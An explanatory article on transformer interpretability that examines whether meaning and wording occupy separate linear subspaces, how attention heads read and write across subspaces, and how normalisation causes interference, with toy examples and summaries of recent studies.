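# Separate linear subspaces for meaning and wording in transformers, how attention heads combine them, and what this implies for feature selectivity

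## What does it mean for meaning and wording to lie in separate subspaces?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current ones are transformers, which represent each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, revise that list layer by layer, and use the final version to make a prediction. The numbers must therefore contain the information that the prediction depends on. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, want to know how the numbers are organised. One proposal is that a word's meaning and its written form occupy different parts of the space that the numbers describe.

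The hypothesis is that a model keeps semantic and textual information in different linear subspaces. Semantic information is what a word or passage means, whatever its spelling or language. Textual information is the exact tokens, spelling and letter case. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) illustrates the difference with the word "boat". A boat is a vehicle that floats, moves by sail or engine and usually carries people, and these facts are semantic. The word itself is a singular English noun in lowercase letters that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat", and these facts are mostly textual. The spelling is a distraction when relating "boat" to "water", but it is needed to find a rhyme, where the meaning doesn't help.

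### How a transformer processes a word

The model first cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while a rare one breaks into several. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the bird name "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Neither "w" nor "ax" has anything to do with birds, so the network has to build the word's meaning from pieces that mostly lack it.

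Each token position gets a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and keeps it through the whole network. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer never replaces it outright. The layer computes something from it and adds the result, a rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in roughly this form:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

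The vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added since. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this arrangement to an addressable memory, in which one component writes to a subspace and a later one reads from it. "Reading" here just means multiplying the vector by a matrix of learned weights.

The two outputs in the formula come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, then adds in a weighted blend of compressed copies of their vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a head that brings the adjectives "scared" and "winged" to the position of "creature", which makes "fly" a more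 likely continuation than "debate". An MLP layer works within one position. It applies a nonlinear function, so it can do what adding and scaling cannot, such as turning separate signals for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a signal for the bridge in San Francisco. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token, and the best match is the most likely next token.

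If dozens of components add to the same vector, a later component that uses only one of those contributions has to recover it from the sum. It can do so cleanly when the contributions point in suitably different directions.

### The geometry, in a room

A vector of three numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the corner of a room. Feucht and colleagues did their arithmetic in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, but the same geometric ideas apply.

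A linear subspace consists of all the vectors one can build by scaling and adding a chosen set of vectors. If the origin is a corner of a room, one arrow from that corner generates a line, and two arrows not on the same line generate a plane, such as the floor. Projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies inside it and drops the rest, much as a lamp straight overhead casts a leaning stick's shadow on the floor. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A matrix that projects the room onto the floor has rank 2, and one that projects it onto a single line has rank 1.

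A single attention head copies through a low-rank matrix, so it passes on only a small part of the information it reads. But when Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of 80 heads that copy word meanings, they got a full-rank matrix, which strictly speaking doesn't pick out a subspace. They then kept only its 256 strongest directions, and word analogies worked as well in the resulting space as they had before. When researchers speak of a "semantic subspace", they have usually found an approximate one like this.

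Two subspaces are orthogonal if every arrow in one is at a right angle to every arrow in the other, like the floor and a vertical pole. The dot product of two such arrows, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, is zero. Separability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the subspaces share no direction. A vertical pole and a leaning pole are separable, so any sum of an arrow along one and an arrow along the other splits back into its two parts in exactly one way. The floor and a wall are not separable, because an arrow along the line where they meet belongs to both.

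### Features as directions, and too many of them

None of this would help much if networks stored information in some knotted, curved form. The linear representation hypothesis is the bet that they mostly do not. In the version that Barez and colleagues give, a concept corresponds to a direction φ. The dot product of φ with the model's vector h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and on this view h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

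h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The classic example of the linear representation hypothesis is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". People use the hypothesis's name for several claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three: that all pairs of words differing in one concept share a subspace, that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the vectors) can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

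The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use such circles to do arithmetic with days. A circle needs a plane rather than a single direction, which is one reason to frame the question about meaning and wording in terms of subspaces.

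A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store far more features than that by giving them directions that are almost orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to compress features into too few dimensions and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was only rarely active, it stored extra ones as well. Features stored this way interfere with one another. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so fully activating one feature makes each neighbour appear about 0.31 active.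 When features are rarely active, such interference is rare too, and a nonlinear step can filter out small false signals. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, because the neurons it predicts, which respond to several unrelated things, can also arise in other ways.

In superposition, a model has more feature directions than dimensions, so those directions can span the whole space, just as five vectors can span a plane. If the directions for meaning spanned all 4,096 dimensions, wording could have no subspace of its own. The two can be separate only if the semantic features are packed into one subspace and the textual features into another. Since packed features are only nearly orthogonal, we should probably require only that the two subspaces be nearly orthogonal as well. Engels and colleagues make this precise by calling two subspaces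 δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to approximate a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the approximation error and the number of directions used, in the hope that each direction will represent one feature.

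### Three strengths of the hypothesis

"Meaning and wording lie in separate subspaces" can be a modest claim or a bold one:

- (a) Readout: a fixed linear map recovers the semantic information from the vector, and another recovers the textual information.
- (b) Removal: one can delete either kind of information and leave the other intact.
- (c) Separate use: the two kinds lie in orthogonal subspaces, and the model's own components use them separately.

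There is a theoretical reason to expect (a). Attention heads copy information through linear maps, and the final comparison with the vocabulary is also linear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any semantic feature the network decodes through such a linear interface must occupy a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts. But their proof considers one feature at a time, so it leaves open whether the subspaces for different features overlap, and (b) depends on that.

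A toy model with three numbers per word shows how (a) can hold while (b) fails. The first number records the kind of thing (1 for a boat, −1 for a goat), the second records whether the word is plural (1) or singular (−1), and the third records letter case (1 for capitals, −1 for lowercase). So "boats" is (1, 1, −1) and "boat" is (1, −1, −1). Plurality is part of the meaning, because it distinguishes several boats from one, and also part of the wording, because it adds an "s". Meaning therefore occupies the first two coordinates and wording (here just the ending and the case) occupies the last two, so they share the second. Both are easy to read out. But deleting the wording means setting the last two numbers to zero, which turns both "boat" and "boats" into (1, 0, 0) and removes the part of the meaning that distinguished them.

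Real models may have something like this shared direction. Feucht and colleagues could turn singular nouns into plurals by vector arithmetic both in the space of heads that copy meanings and in the space of heads that copy tokens. Adding the "s" of "searches" to a verb worked only in the token-copying space. Either a shared direction or two separate copies of the same fact would explain the result for nouns. If there are two copies, removal might still work.

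Syntax offers a cleaner case. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) took the large model DeepSeek-V3 and averaged its vectors over sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", so that the different meanings roughly cancelled and the shared syntax remained. To isolate meaning, they averaged the vectors for translations of one sentence into six languages. They then removed the component along one of these averages from each sentence's vector and checked whether it still resembled the vectors of sentences with the same structure or the same meaning. Each removal took away much of the similarity it targeted, which supports (a) at least in part. Removing meaning left syntax almost unchanged, but removing syntax did more damage to meaning. The method deletes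 a different direction for every sentence, so it falls short of identifying two fixed subspaces. Still, syntax and meaning seem to be partly readable by linear methods, though not cleanly removable in both directions.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) works with the linear subspace hypothesis, a demanding claim that all the information about a concept such as verbal number lies in one subspace, so that deleting the subspace would remove the concept completely. The paper reports that deleting a subspace erased most of the information about verbal number and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. It also has to correct for features that are merely correlated in text. This problem is severe for meaning and wording because the exact spelling of a word nearly fixes its meaning, apart from ambiguous cases like "bank". As long as the spelling survives in the vector, a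 powerful enough nonlinear readout could recover the meaning from it. The sensible form of (b) therefore concerns what linear readouts, or the model's own later layers, can still recover after the deletion.

Suppose (b) does hold. It still falls short of (c), and a two-number example shows why. Let meaning point along (1, 0) and wording along (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees apart. A word with 2 units of meaning and 1 of wording has the vector

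2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6)

Dividing the second number by 0.6 gives the wording, 1. Subtracting 1 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (2, 0), which is exactly the meaning. Subtracting the meaning instead leaves exactly the wording, (0.8, 0.6). So we can remove either one without changing the other, even though the subspaces are far from orthogonal.

The example also doesn't show how the model uses the vector. A later component that takes the dot product with (1, 0) gets 2.8, which mixes meaning with wording. One that takes the dot product with (1, −4/3) gets 2, the value for meaning alone. A researcher can always use the second formula, but only experiments on the network can show whether its weights do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers separate use as a possible explanation for one of its results. In experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, researchers added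 the vector for a concept to the activations over a line of text, and the models could often both name the concept and repeat the text. The researchers speculate that the two may lie in different subspaces of the same layers and be fetched by different heads, or that the heads for one job may work in earlier layers than the heads for the other.

Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on the coordinates used. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a set of word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, without changing what the model computes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom at the output, where such a change leaves every predicted probability the same. In the example above, one could rewrite the vector as its amounts of meaning and wording, (2, 1), which would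 put the two directions at right angles without changing any prediction. There is less freedom inside the network, because transformers rescale each vector by its overall size before most components read it, and stretching the space alters that size. Even so, a claim of orthogonality needs a reason for measuring angles in a particular way. The survey of the hypothesis describes one candidate, a "causal inner product" that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

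In the vision model Swin-Base, a picture's content and artistic style separate more cleanly when their subspaces don't have to be orthogonal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for transformations that put one property in one block of coordinates, a second property in another, and everything else in a third. They tried reordering the neurons, rotating the space (which yields orthogonal subspaces), and applying any invertible linear map that does not stretch the space too much. After reordering, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio rose to 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.

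Dropping orthogonality mattered much less for syntax and meaning in language models. Here, a score of 0 means that both subspaces find the right match equally often, and 1 means that only the intended one does. Syntax scored 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general map, while meaning scored 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. These tests retrieve similar sentences but don't check what the model does when a subspace is removed, so they provide evidence about the geometry in (c) but not about whether the model uses the subspaces. The matching paraphrases also tended to share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so some of what their semantic subspace captures may be wording.

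### Rival pictures

There are two alternatives to separate subspaces. In the first, the model gives each combination of features its own direction, such as one for "boat, plural, lowercase" and another for "boat, plural, capitals". This joint representation needs many more dimensions, because the numbers of options multiply instead of adding. A linear readout can still detect "boat" by summing over all the directions that involve it, but there is no single direction for capitals that works the same way for every word.

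In the second picture, there is no boundary between meaning and wording. Some properties are hard to assign to either one (a capital letter turns "polish" into "Polish"), and the model's space may change gradually from meaning to wording. Splitting the space into orthogonal parts could hide this, as a study of a different question shows. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) split the vectors of eighteen models into four orthogonal parts: the direction of the predicted token, two slices of the directions in which prompts differ most, and the large remainder. In ten of the models, Guda scrambled one part at a time during text generation. Scrambling the first slice changed the output almost at once. Scrambling the second changed it after 5.6 tokens on average, and scrambling the strongest directions of the remainder changed it after 6.5, a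 negligible difference. The method had made these last two parts orthogonal even though scrambling them had nearly the same effect, and Guda concludes that the labels are cuts through a continuum. Guda's parts were not defined by meaning or wording, but any method that divides a space this way will produce orthogonal parts, so researchers have to show separately that the division matches a difference in how the model works.

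### Syntax and language are further kinds of information

The vector for "boat" carries more than meaning and wording. Syntax is neither, since the sentences about observing the rules and seeing the stars have the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings and few words in common. The language of a text is distinct from all three. "Waxwing" and the Russian "свиристель" name the same bird, and Feucht and colleagues propose that the heads that copy word meanings produce the same output for both. The language must then be represented elsewhere, or the model could not continue in Russian. Spelling does not always identify the language, because "hotel" has the same letters and the same meaning in English and Spanish.

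A test that swaps "boat" for the French "bateau" keeps the meaning but changes both the language and the spelling, so either change could explain a difference in the vectors. Swapping "boat" for "BOAT" changes only how the word looks.

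## How does an attention head combine information from different subspaces?

An attention head has two separate sets of weights. One determines how much the head draws on each position in the text. The other determines what the head copies from there and along which directions it adds the copy to the receiving vector. A head can therefore find a word by its spelling and copy its meaning, or the reverse.

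### Where a head looks and what it copies

Let x be the vector at the receiving position, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the vectors at the positions it can draw on. The head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a short vector, the query, and multiplies each y by W_K to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score:

score(t) = (W_Q x) · (W_K yₜ) = xᵀ W_QK yₜ

Here W_QK stands for W_Qᵀ W_K, and xᵀ is x as a row instead of a column. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

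a(t) = e^score(t) / (e^score(1) + e^score(2) + …)

Two further matrices govern the copying. W_V compresses each source vector to the head's size and W_O expands the result to full length, so only their product, W_OV = W_O W_V, matters for what arrives. A layer runs its heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) gives the whole update, before any normalisation, as

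new x = x + Σ a⁽ʰ⁾(t) W_OV⁽ʰ⁾ yₜ

where the sum runs over all heads h and all source positions t. In GPT-2 small, a vector has 768 numbers but a query or key has only 64. W_QK and W_OV therefore have rank 64 at most, and a single head can compare or copy no more than 64 independent directions.

If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is linear in the source vectors y. Doubling every y doubles the output, and if each y is the sum of a meaning part and a wording part, the output splits into the same two parts. The weights themselves depend nonlinearly on the vectors. Each score contains products of numbers from the destination vector x with numbers from y, so doubling both vectors quadruples the score, which the softmax then exponentiates.

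A toy model with four numbers per word shows how a head can select by letter case and copy meaning. The first two numbers record meaning, with (1, 0) for a boat and (0, 1) for a goat. The last two record wording, here only letter case, with (1, 0) for lowercase and (0, 1) for capitals. So "BOAT" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "goat" is (0, 1, 1, 0). If the receiving vector is (0, 0, 0, 1), which stands for capitals and no particular meaning, and W_QK compares only the last two numbers, then "BOAT" scores 1 and "goat" scores 0. These scores give them attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If W_OV copies only the first two numbers, the head adds (0.73, 0.27, 0, 0). Multiplying W_QK by ten raises the attention weight on "BOAT" to 0.99995, so a head with large weights in W_QK can copy almost entirely from one position.

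If we return to the smaller W_QK and double the vector for "BOAT" to (2, 0, 0, 2), its score rises from 1 to 2 and its attention weight rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The head then copies 1.76 units of boat instead of 0.73. With the attention weight frozen at 0.73, it would copy 1.46.

### Merging one word's meaning with another's wording

Suppose two heads each put nearly all their attention on one word. A meaning head attends to "BOAT" and copies (1, 0, 0, 0). A wording head attends to "goat" and copies (0, 0, 1, 0). Apart from what the receiving vector already held, the sum is (1, 0, 1, 0), which represents lowercase "boat". Neither source word had this combination of meaning and case, and the model doesn't need a stored entry for it. A later component can still read the meaning from the first two numbers and the case from the last two.

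This works only because the heads write to different subspaces, since reading from different ones isn't enough. Suppose that the wording head's W_OV sends lowercase to the first coordinate instead of the third. Both heads now add (1, 0, 0, 0), and the sum is (2, 0, 0, 0). The sum would be the same if both heads had copied the meaning of "BOAT", so no later component could detect from it that one of the two units came from the letter case of "goat".

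*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) builds this point into a theory of simplified transformers that have attention but no MLPs. A head can write only through its W_OV matrix, and a later head has to read the information from wherever that matrix put it. Information can pass through one head in each layer or skip the layer, so L layers of H heads give (H + 1)^L possible routes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 23 trillion routes that all share 768 dimensions.

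The induction circuit is a well-known case of such a hand-over, which Menary and colleagues illustrate with the name "Harry Potter". When the name first appears in the text, an early head copies the identity of "Harry" to the position of "Potter", into a subspace for the preceding token. If "Harry" appears again later, another head compares its identity with the contents of those subspaces, finds the match at "Potter", and copies "Potter" forward as the prediction. The vector at "Potter" holds two token identities, its own and that of the preceding token. They must be kept apart, because a head that did not separate them would predict "Potter" after "Potter". The heads that copy word meanings and those that copy exact tokens are both variants of the second head in this circuit.

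### What averaging loses

Separate subspaces have a cost when a head spreads its attention. An equal average of "BOAT" and "goat" is

½ (1, 0, 0, 1) + ½ (0, 1, 1, 0) = (½, ½, ½, ½)

An equal average of "boat", (1, 0, 1, 0), and "GOAT", (0, 1, 0, 1), is (½, ½, ½, ½), the same as the average of "BOAT" and "goat". The vector records that there was a boat, a goat, a lowercase word and a word in capitals, but not which word was in capitals. No later computation on this vector can recover that, because both pairs produce the same vector.

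A joint representation, with a separate coordinate for each of the four combinations, would keep the pairing. If the coordinates are in the order "boat", "BOAT", "goat", "GOAT", the average of "BOAT" and "goat" is (0, ½, ½, 0), and the average of "boat" and "GOAT" is (½, 0, 0, ½). But with 1,000 meanings and 1,000 written forms, a joint representation needs a million dimensions, unless the model uses superposition, while separate subspaces need 2,000.

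After a head combines vectors from several positions, the original vectors stay at those positions, so a later head can attend to just one of them. To select it, the later head's query-key computation must use information that distinguishes that vector from the others.

### Matching by several properties at once

If each vector is a meaning part plus a wording part, the attention score is a sum of four terms: meaning with meaning, wording with wording, and two cross terms that pair meaning with wording. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used a finer version of this expansion on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split each vector into the features of a sparse autoencoder and looked for the pairs that contributed most to each score.

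One prompt used by Kamath and colleagues mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". At the end of the prompt, features for "Mary" matched features at "Sue" that represent the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The cross terms between these two matches were weak. The first match concerns an exact token and the second a kind of person, so textual and semantic comparisons seem to contribute separately to the same attention scores. Kamath and colleagues warn that this is a drastic simplification, since several other interactions also contributed.

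They also tested changing only the matching. In a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, they scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the score calculations of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads. Although the name was still available to copy, the model stopped repeating it and produced generic names for aunts instead.

This approach needs a dictionary of features in advance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only pairs of examples. To find the directions a head uses to match one property, the researchers collect two groups of query-key pairs, one in which the query and key match in that property and one in which they don't. They keep everything else the same across the groups. For each pair, they multiply every number in the query by every number in the key and put the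 products in a table. They then average the tables within each group and subtract one average from the other.

In a two-number example, a query is (m, w) and a key is (m′, w′), where m and m′ represent meaning, w and w′ represent wording, and each number is 1 or −1 equally often. In the matching group, m′ = m, so the product mm′ averages 1. In the other group, m′ = −m, so it averages −1. If w and w′ vary independently, all other entries in the two tables average 0. The difference between the tables is therefore 2 in the meaning-meaning entry and 0 elsewhere, so it has rank 1 and its only direction is the one for meaning. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of the difference table lists its directions by strength and shows how many of them matter.

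Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads they had trained on artificial data with two known hidden variables. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions, and the method's counts were wrong.

The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, open models from Meta and Alibaba. One experiment examined heads that pick out the members of a category from a list, such as the fruits. In Llama, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) corresponded to a single direction. When the researchers swapped two words' components in the five-dimensional subspace formed by these directions, much of the attention moved from one word to the other, far more than with a random subspace of the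 same size. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads also use properties that the five directions don't capture.

The other experiment addresses the lost pairings. Its prompts state where nine objects are (the jam is in box Z, for example) and then ask where one of them is. A head can find the right box by the object's order in the list or by its identity. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object but varied its place in the list. To isolate identity, they kept the place the same but replaced the object, for example swapping the jam for a pen. In Llama, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Exchanging either component between two boxes moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. So each box carries tags that identify its object, and a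 head can use them to select one box instead of averaging over all nine.

The nine or ten dimensions of the identity component, which Lee and colleagues call "lexical", could encode meaning, wording or both, because swapping "jam" for "pen" changes the meaning along with the spelling. The experiment shows that a head can match by several low-dimensional properties and add up the results, but it does not show that meaning and wording are two of those properties.

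### Normalisation makes subspaces interfere

The formulas so far leave out Pre-Norm, which rescales each vector to a standard length before an attention layer processes it. This keeps training stable. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides the vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant.

Dividing a vector by its length makes the scaled signal in each subspace depend on the strength of the signal in the other. The vector for "boat", (1, 0, 1, 0), has length √2, so scaling it to length 1 gives about (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). If the wording signal becomes three times as strong, the vector is (1, 0, 3, 0), its length is √10, and the scaled version is about (0.32, 0, 0.95, 0). The original meaning signal has not changed, but a head that uses only the first two coordinates now receives less than half as strong a meaning signal as before.

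Menary and colleagues appear to have been the first to analyse this effect. They define a semantic subspace more broadly than usual, as any independent part of the vector that can fully determine where a head attends, so position in the text counts as well. Without normalisation, heads can use such subspaces separately if they are linearly independent. With Pre-Norm, they prove, the subspaces must be "orthogonal spheres". The reason is visible in the formula for length. If a vector consists of a meaning part m and a wording part w, then

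length² = |m|² + |w|² + 2 m · w

For w not to affect how strongly a head reads m, this quantity must be the same for every pairing of meaning and wording. That requires all meaning vectors to have the same length (so that they lie on a sphere, or a circle in two dimensions), all wording vectors to have the same length, and the two subspaces to be orthogonal. "BOAT", "boat", "GOAT" and "goat" each have a total length of √2 and satisfy the condition, while (1, 0, 3, 0) violates it.

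This result gives orthogonality a function, since the angle between the subspaces affects what the next layer receives. The condition also removes one degree of freedom from each subspace, because the length of its part of the vector can no longer represent how strongly something holds.

If the condition fails, the effect depends on which vector has the wrong length. Rescaling a query multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest, but rescaling a single key can change the order. If two tokens score 100 and 95, the softmax gives the first 99.3% of the attention. Shrinking the first token's key by a tenth lowers its score to 90, and the second token then gets 99.3%. Menary and colleagues call this switch in attention "circuit collapse". In the induction circuit, a head meant to attend to the preceding token would attend to a different one.

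Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition, then added artificial noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values to see how sensitive the models were. In their main model, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns collapsed at a noise level of 11%. In two variants, the same share collapsed at 7.5% and 5.5%. Noise of only 1% in all layers at once lowered accuracy by about a tenth, though most of that damage came through heads with more diffuse attention. The lengths of the vectors that heads attended to were fairly uniform, with 90% of them within 20% of the median. This is weak support for the theory, because a vector's total length can be constant even if it contains no separate subspaces. The researchers say they have not directly observed either independent subspaces or natural interference between them.

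They also tried a remedy, QKV-Norm, which normalises the query, key and value vectors after the head has multiplied by its matrices. A head that keeps only the meaning then gets (1, 0) from both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3, 0), and the subspaces only have to be linearly independent. In practice it did not help. Accuracy per token was 91.0% with QKV-Norm and 91.4% with Pre-Norm on problems like those in training, 82.5% and 87.5% on problems of intermediate complexity unlike those in training, and 46.8% and 66.7% on problems of increased complexity. If interference between subspaces had been the main obstacle to generalising, one would expect QKV-Norm to have done better. Perhaps Pre-Norm models learn to keep the interference small, or perhaps the constraint that Pre-Norm imposes is itself useful.

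Later work has not settled the question. *HybridNorm* (2025) reports more stable training and better performance from combining QKV-Norm in attention with a different arrangement around the MLP layers, but because it combines the two, this result doesn't isolate the effect of separating subspaces. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) cites the interference result as a motivation for splitting the residual stream into blocks and normalising each one separately. The complete design improved on a standard model with 123 million parameters, but versions with three blocks and with one block were statistically indistinguishable, and in a smaller model one block did best, so separate normalisation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. This is a poor test of the theory, though, because the design doesn't assign a kind of information to each block, and attention and MLP layers mix the blocks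 freely.

The learned constants in RMSNorm offer another possible defence. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests that a model could use constants near zero to suppress irrelevant dimensions and so isolate the subspace that the next attention layer needs. The paper describes this as a correlational observation about the weights. The model multiplies by these constants after dividing by the vector's length, so they can suppress a dimension but cannot undo its effect on the scale of the others.

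### What the residual stream is linear in

Calling the residual stream linear can mislead, as the "boat" example shows. Adding (0, 0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0) leaves the meaning coordinates unchanged, but after normalisation the meaning component of the next head's input drops from 0.71 to 0.32. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains which relationships are linear. The vector at any layer is the sum of the earlier layers' contributions, so it is linear in them. It isn't linear in the previous layer's vector, and it doesn't respond linearly when a researcher adds a vector partway through the network. Every later layer then computes something different, mainly because of the MLPs and normalisation, but also because attention draws on other positions.

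The note argues that the plain sum is of little use to researchers, since even a network without residual connections has a trivial one, in which the latest layer has weight 1 and all earlier layers have weight 0. Methods that add vectors to the residual stream often work anyway, but it argues that researchers should justify them by their results and not by the architecture. Claims about separate subspaces also need experimental support. The algebra of attention shows that a model could merge a meaning with a wording and recover both, but experiments are needed to determine whether changing one subspace leaves the other unchanged ten layers later.

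### Heads that move position into new directions

One experiment concerns position in the text, which is neither meaning nor wording. GPT-2 starts by adding a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) found that five heads in the second and third layers of GPT-2 small write this information into the residual stream a second time, mostly along new directions. For a given token, position explains 90 to 99% of the variation in what these heads write. But only 0.2 to 18.8% of each head's positional output lies in the subspace of the original position vectors.

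Three of the heads do this through their attention weights, so an analysis that holds those weights fixed would miss it. These heads attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The marker's vector is the same wherever the receiving token stands, so the heads can't copy position from it, but the amount of attention they give it varies. In one head, the receiving token's position vector predicts 99.6% of that variation. The head therefore adds more or less of a fixed vector depending on the token's position. Shifts in attention to nearby tokens provide the rest of the position signal.

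Adler and colleagues tested whether the model uses the second copy by deleting a 20-dimensional subspace from the output of the five heads while leaving the original position vectors in place. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1.2% less probability on (geometric) average. Deleting the same subspace from other heads in the second layer raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, which they calculate as 38 times less. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because those other heads write little into the subspace to begin with. Deleting a random subspace of the same size is a more informative control, and it raised the loss by 0.0011 nats, about 11 times less. The overall effect is small, but it was more than twice as large for tokens inside numbers. The deletion mainly changed the attention patterns of heads in the third layer, so those heads evidently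 rely on the second copy even though the original is still available.

The new directions are only partly separate from one another. Two of the heads write into much the same subspace, with an overlap of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another pair overlaps by just 0.02, which is still above the 0.004 expected by chance. Adler and colleagues offer the interpretation that the rewriting gives later heads a cleaner signal, free of the token content that shares directions with the original position vectors. They found no comparable group of heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which builds position directly into the comparison of queries and keys and so keeps it out of the vectors that heads copy.

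## Why would training produce separate subspaces?

A language model's training objective measures only how well the model predicts the next token. No term in the objective rewards keeping position separate from token identity, as GPT-2 partly does, or meaning separate from wording. If models separate these kinds of information anyway, the cause must be the architecture, the data, or how gradient descent searches for good weights.

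### What a linear readout guarantees

Saurez and colleagues look for the cause in the architecture. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem assumes a transformer in which every layer adds its output to the residual stream and the same weights apply at every position. It also assumes that copying through a head's W_OV matrix is linear, as is the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each vocabulary token. They define a "semantic feature" as any function that assigns a value to a context, so the term covers both the country a sentence is about and whether a word is in capitals.

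The theorem covers features that they call communicable. At least two contexts must share a value of the feature, and some fixed weighted sum of a linear map's outputs must give a number that depends only on that value. If h(c) is the vector in context c, W is the map and φ holds the weights, that number is

φᵀ W h(c) = w · h(c), where w = Wᵀφ

Neither W nor φ depends on the text, so w is the same in every context. If "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" have the same feature value, their vectors have the same dot product with w, so they can differ in any direction perpendicular to w but not along w. The readout gets all its information about the feature from the component along w, so the line through w is the invariant subspace. A feature with K values needs at most K − 1 such directions.

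The proof is short because the definition of a communicable feature already contains most of the conclusion. If one linear readout works in every context, there is a fixed direction to read from. The more substantive claim is that heads and the unembedding have to use features in this way. Other parts of the network don't have to. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in query-key comparisons may not have the same invariance, and an MLP layer can respond to nonlinear patterns. If a model used a word's spelling only to determine where a head attends, the theorem would not constrain how the model stores the spelling.

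To see what happens without a linear output, the researchers replaced a two-layer transformer's usual unembedding with an MLP and trained the model to divide modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12). The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circle instead, and the probe succeeded in all of those runs and only in those runs. A nonlinear output therefore permits representations that no linear probe can read, though it doesn't prevent linear ones.

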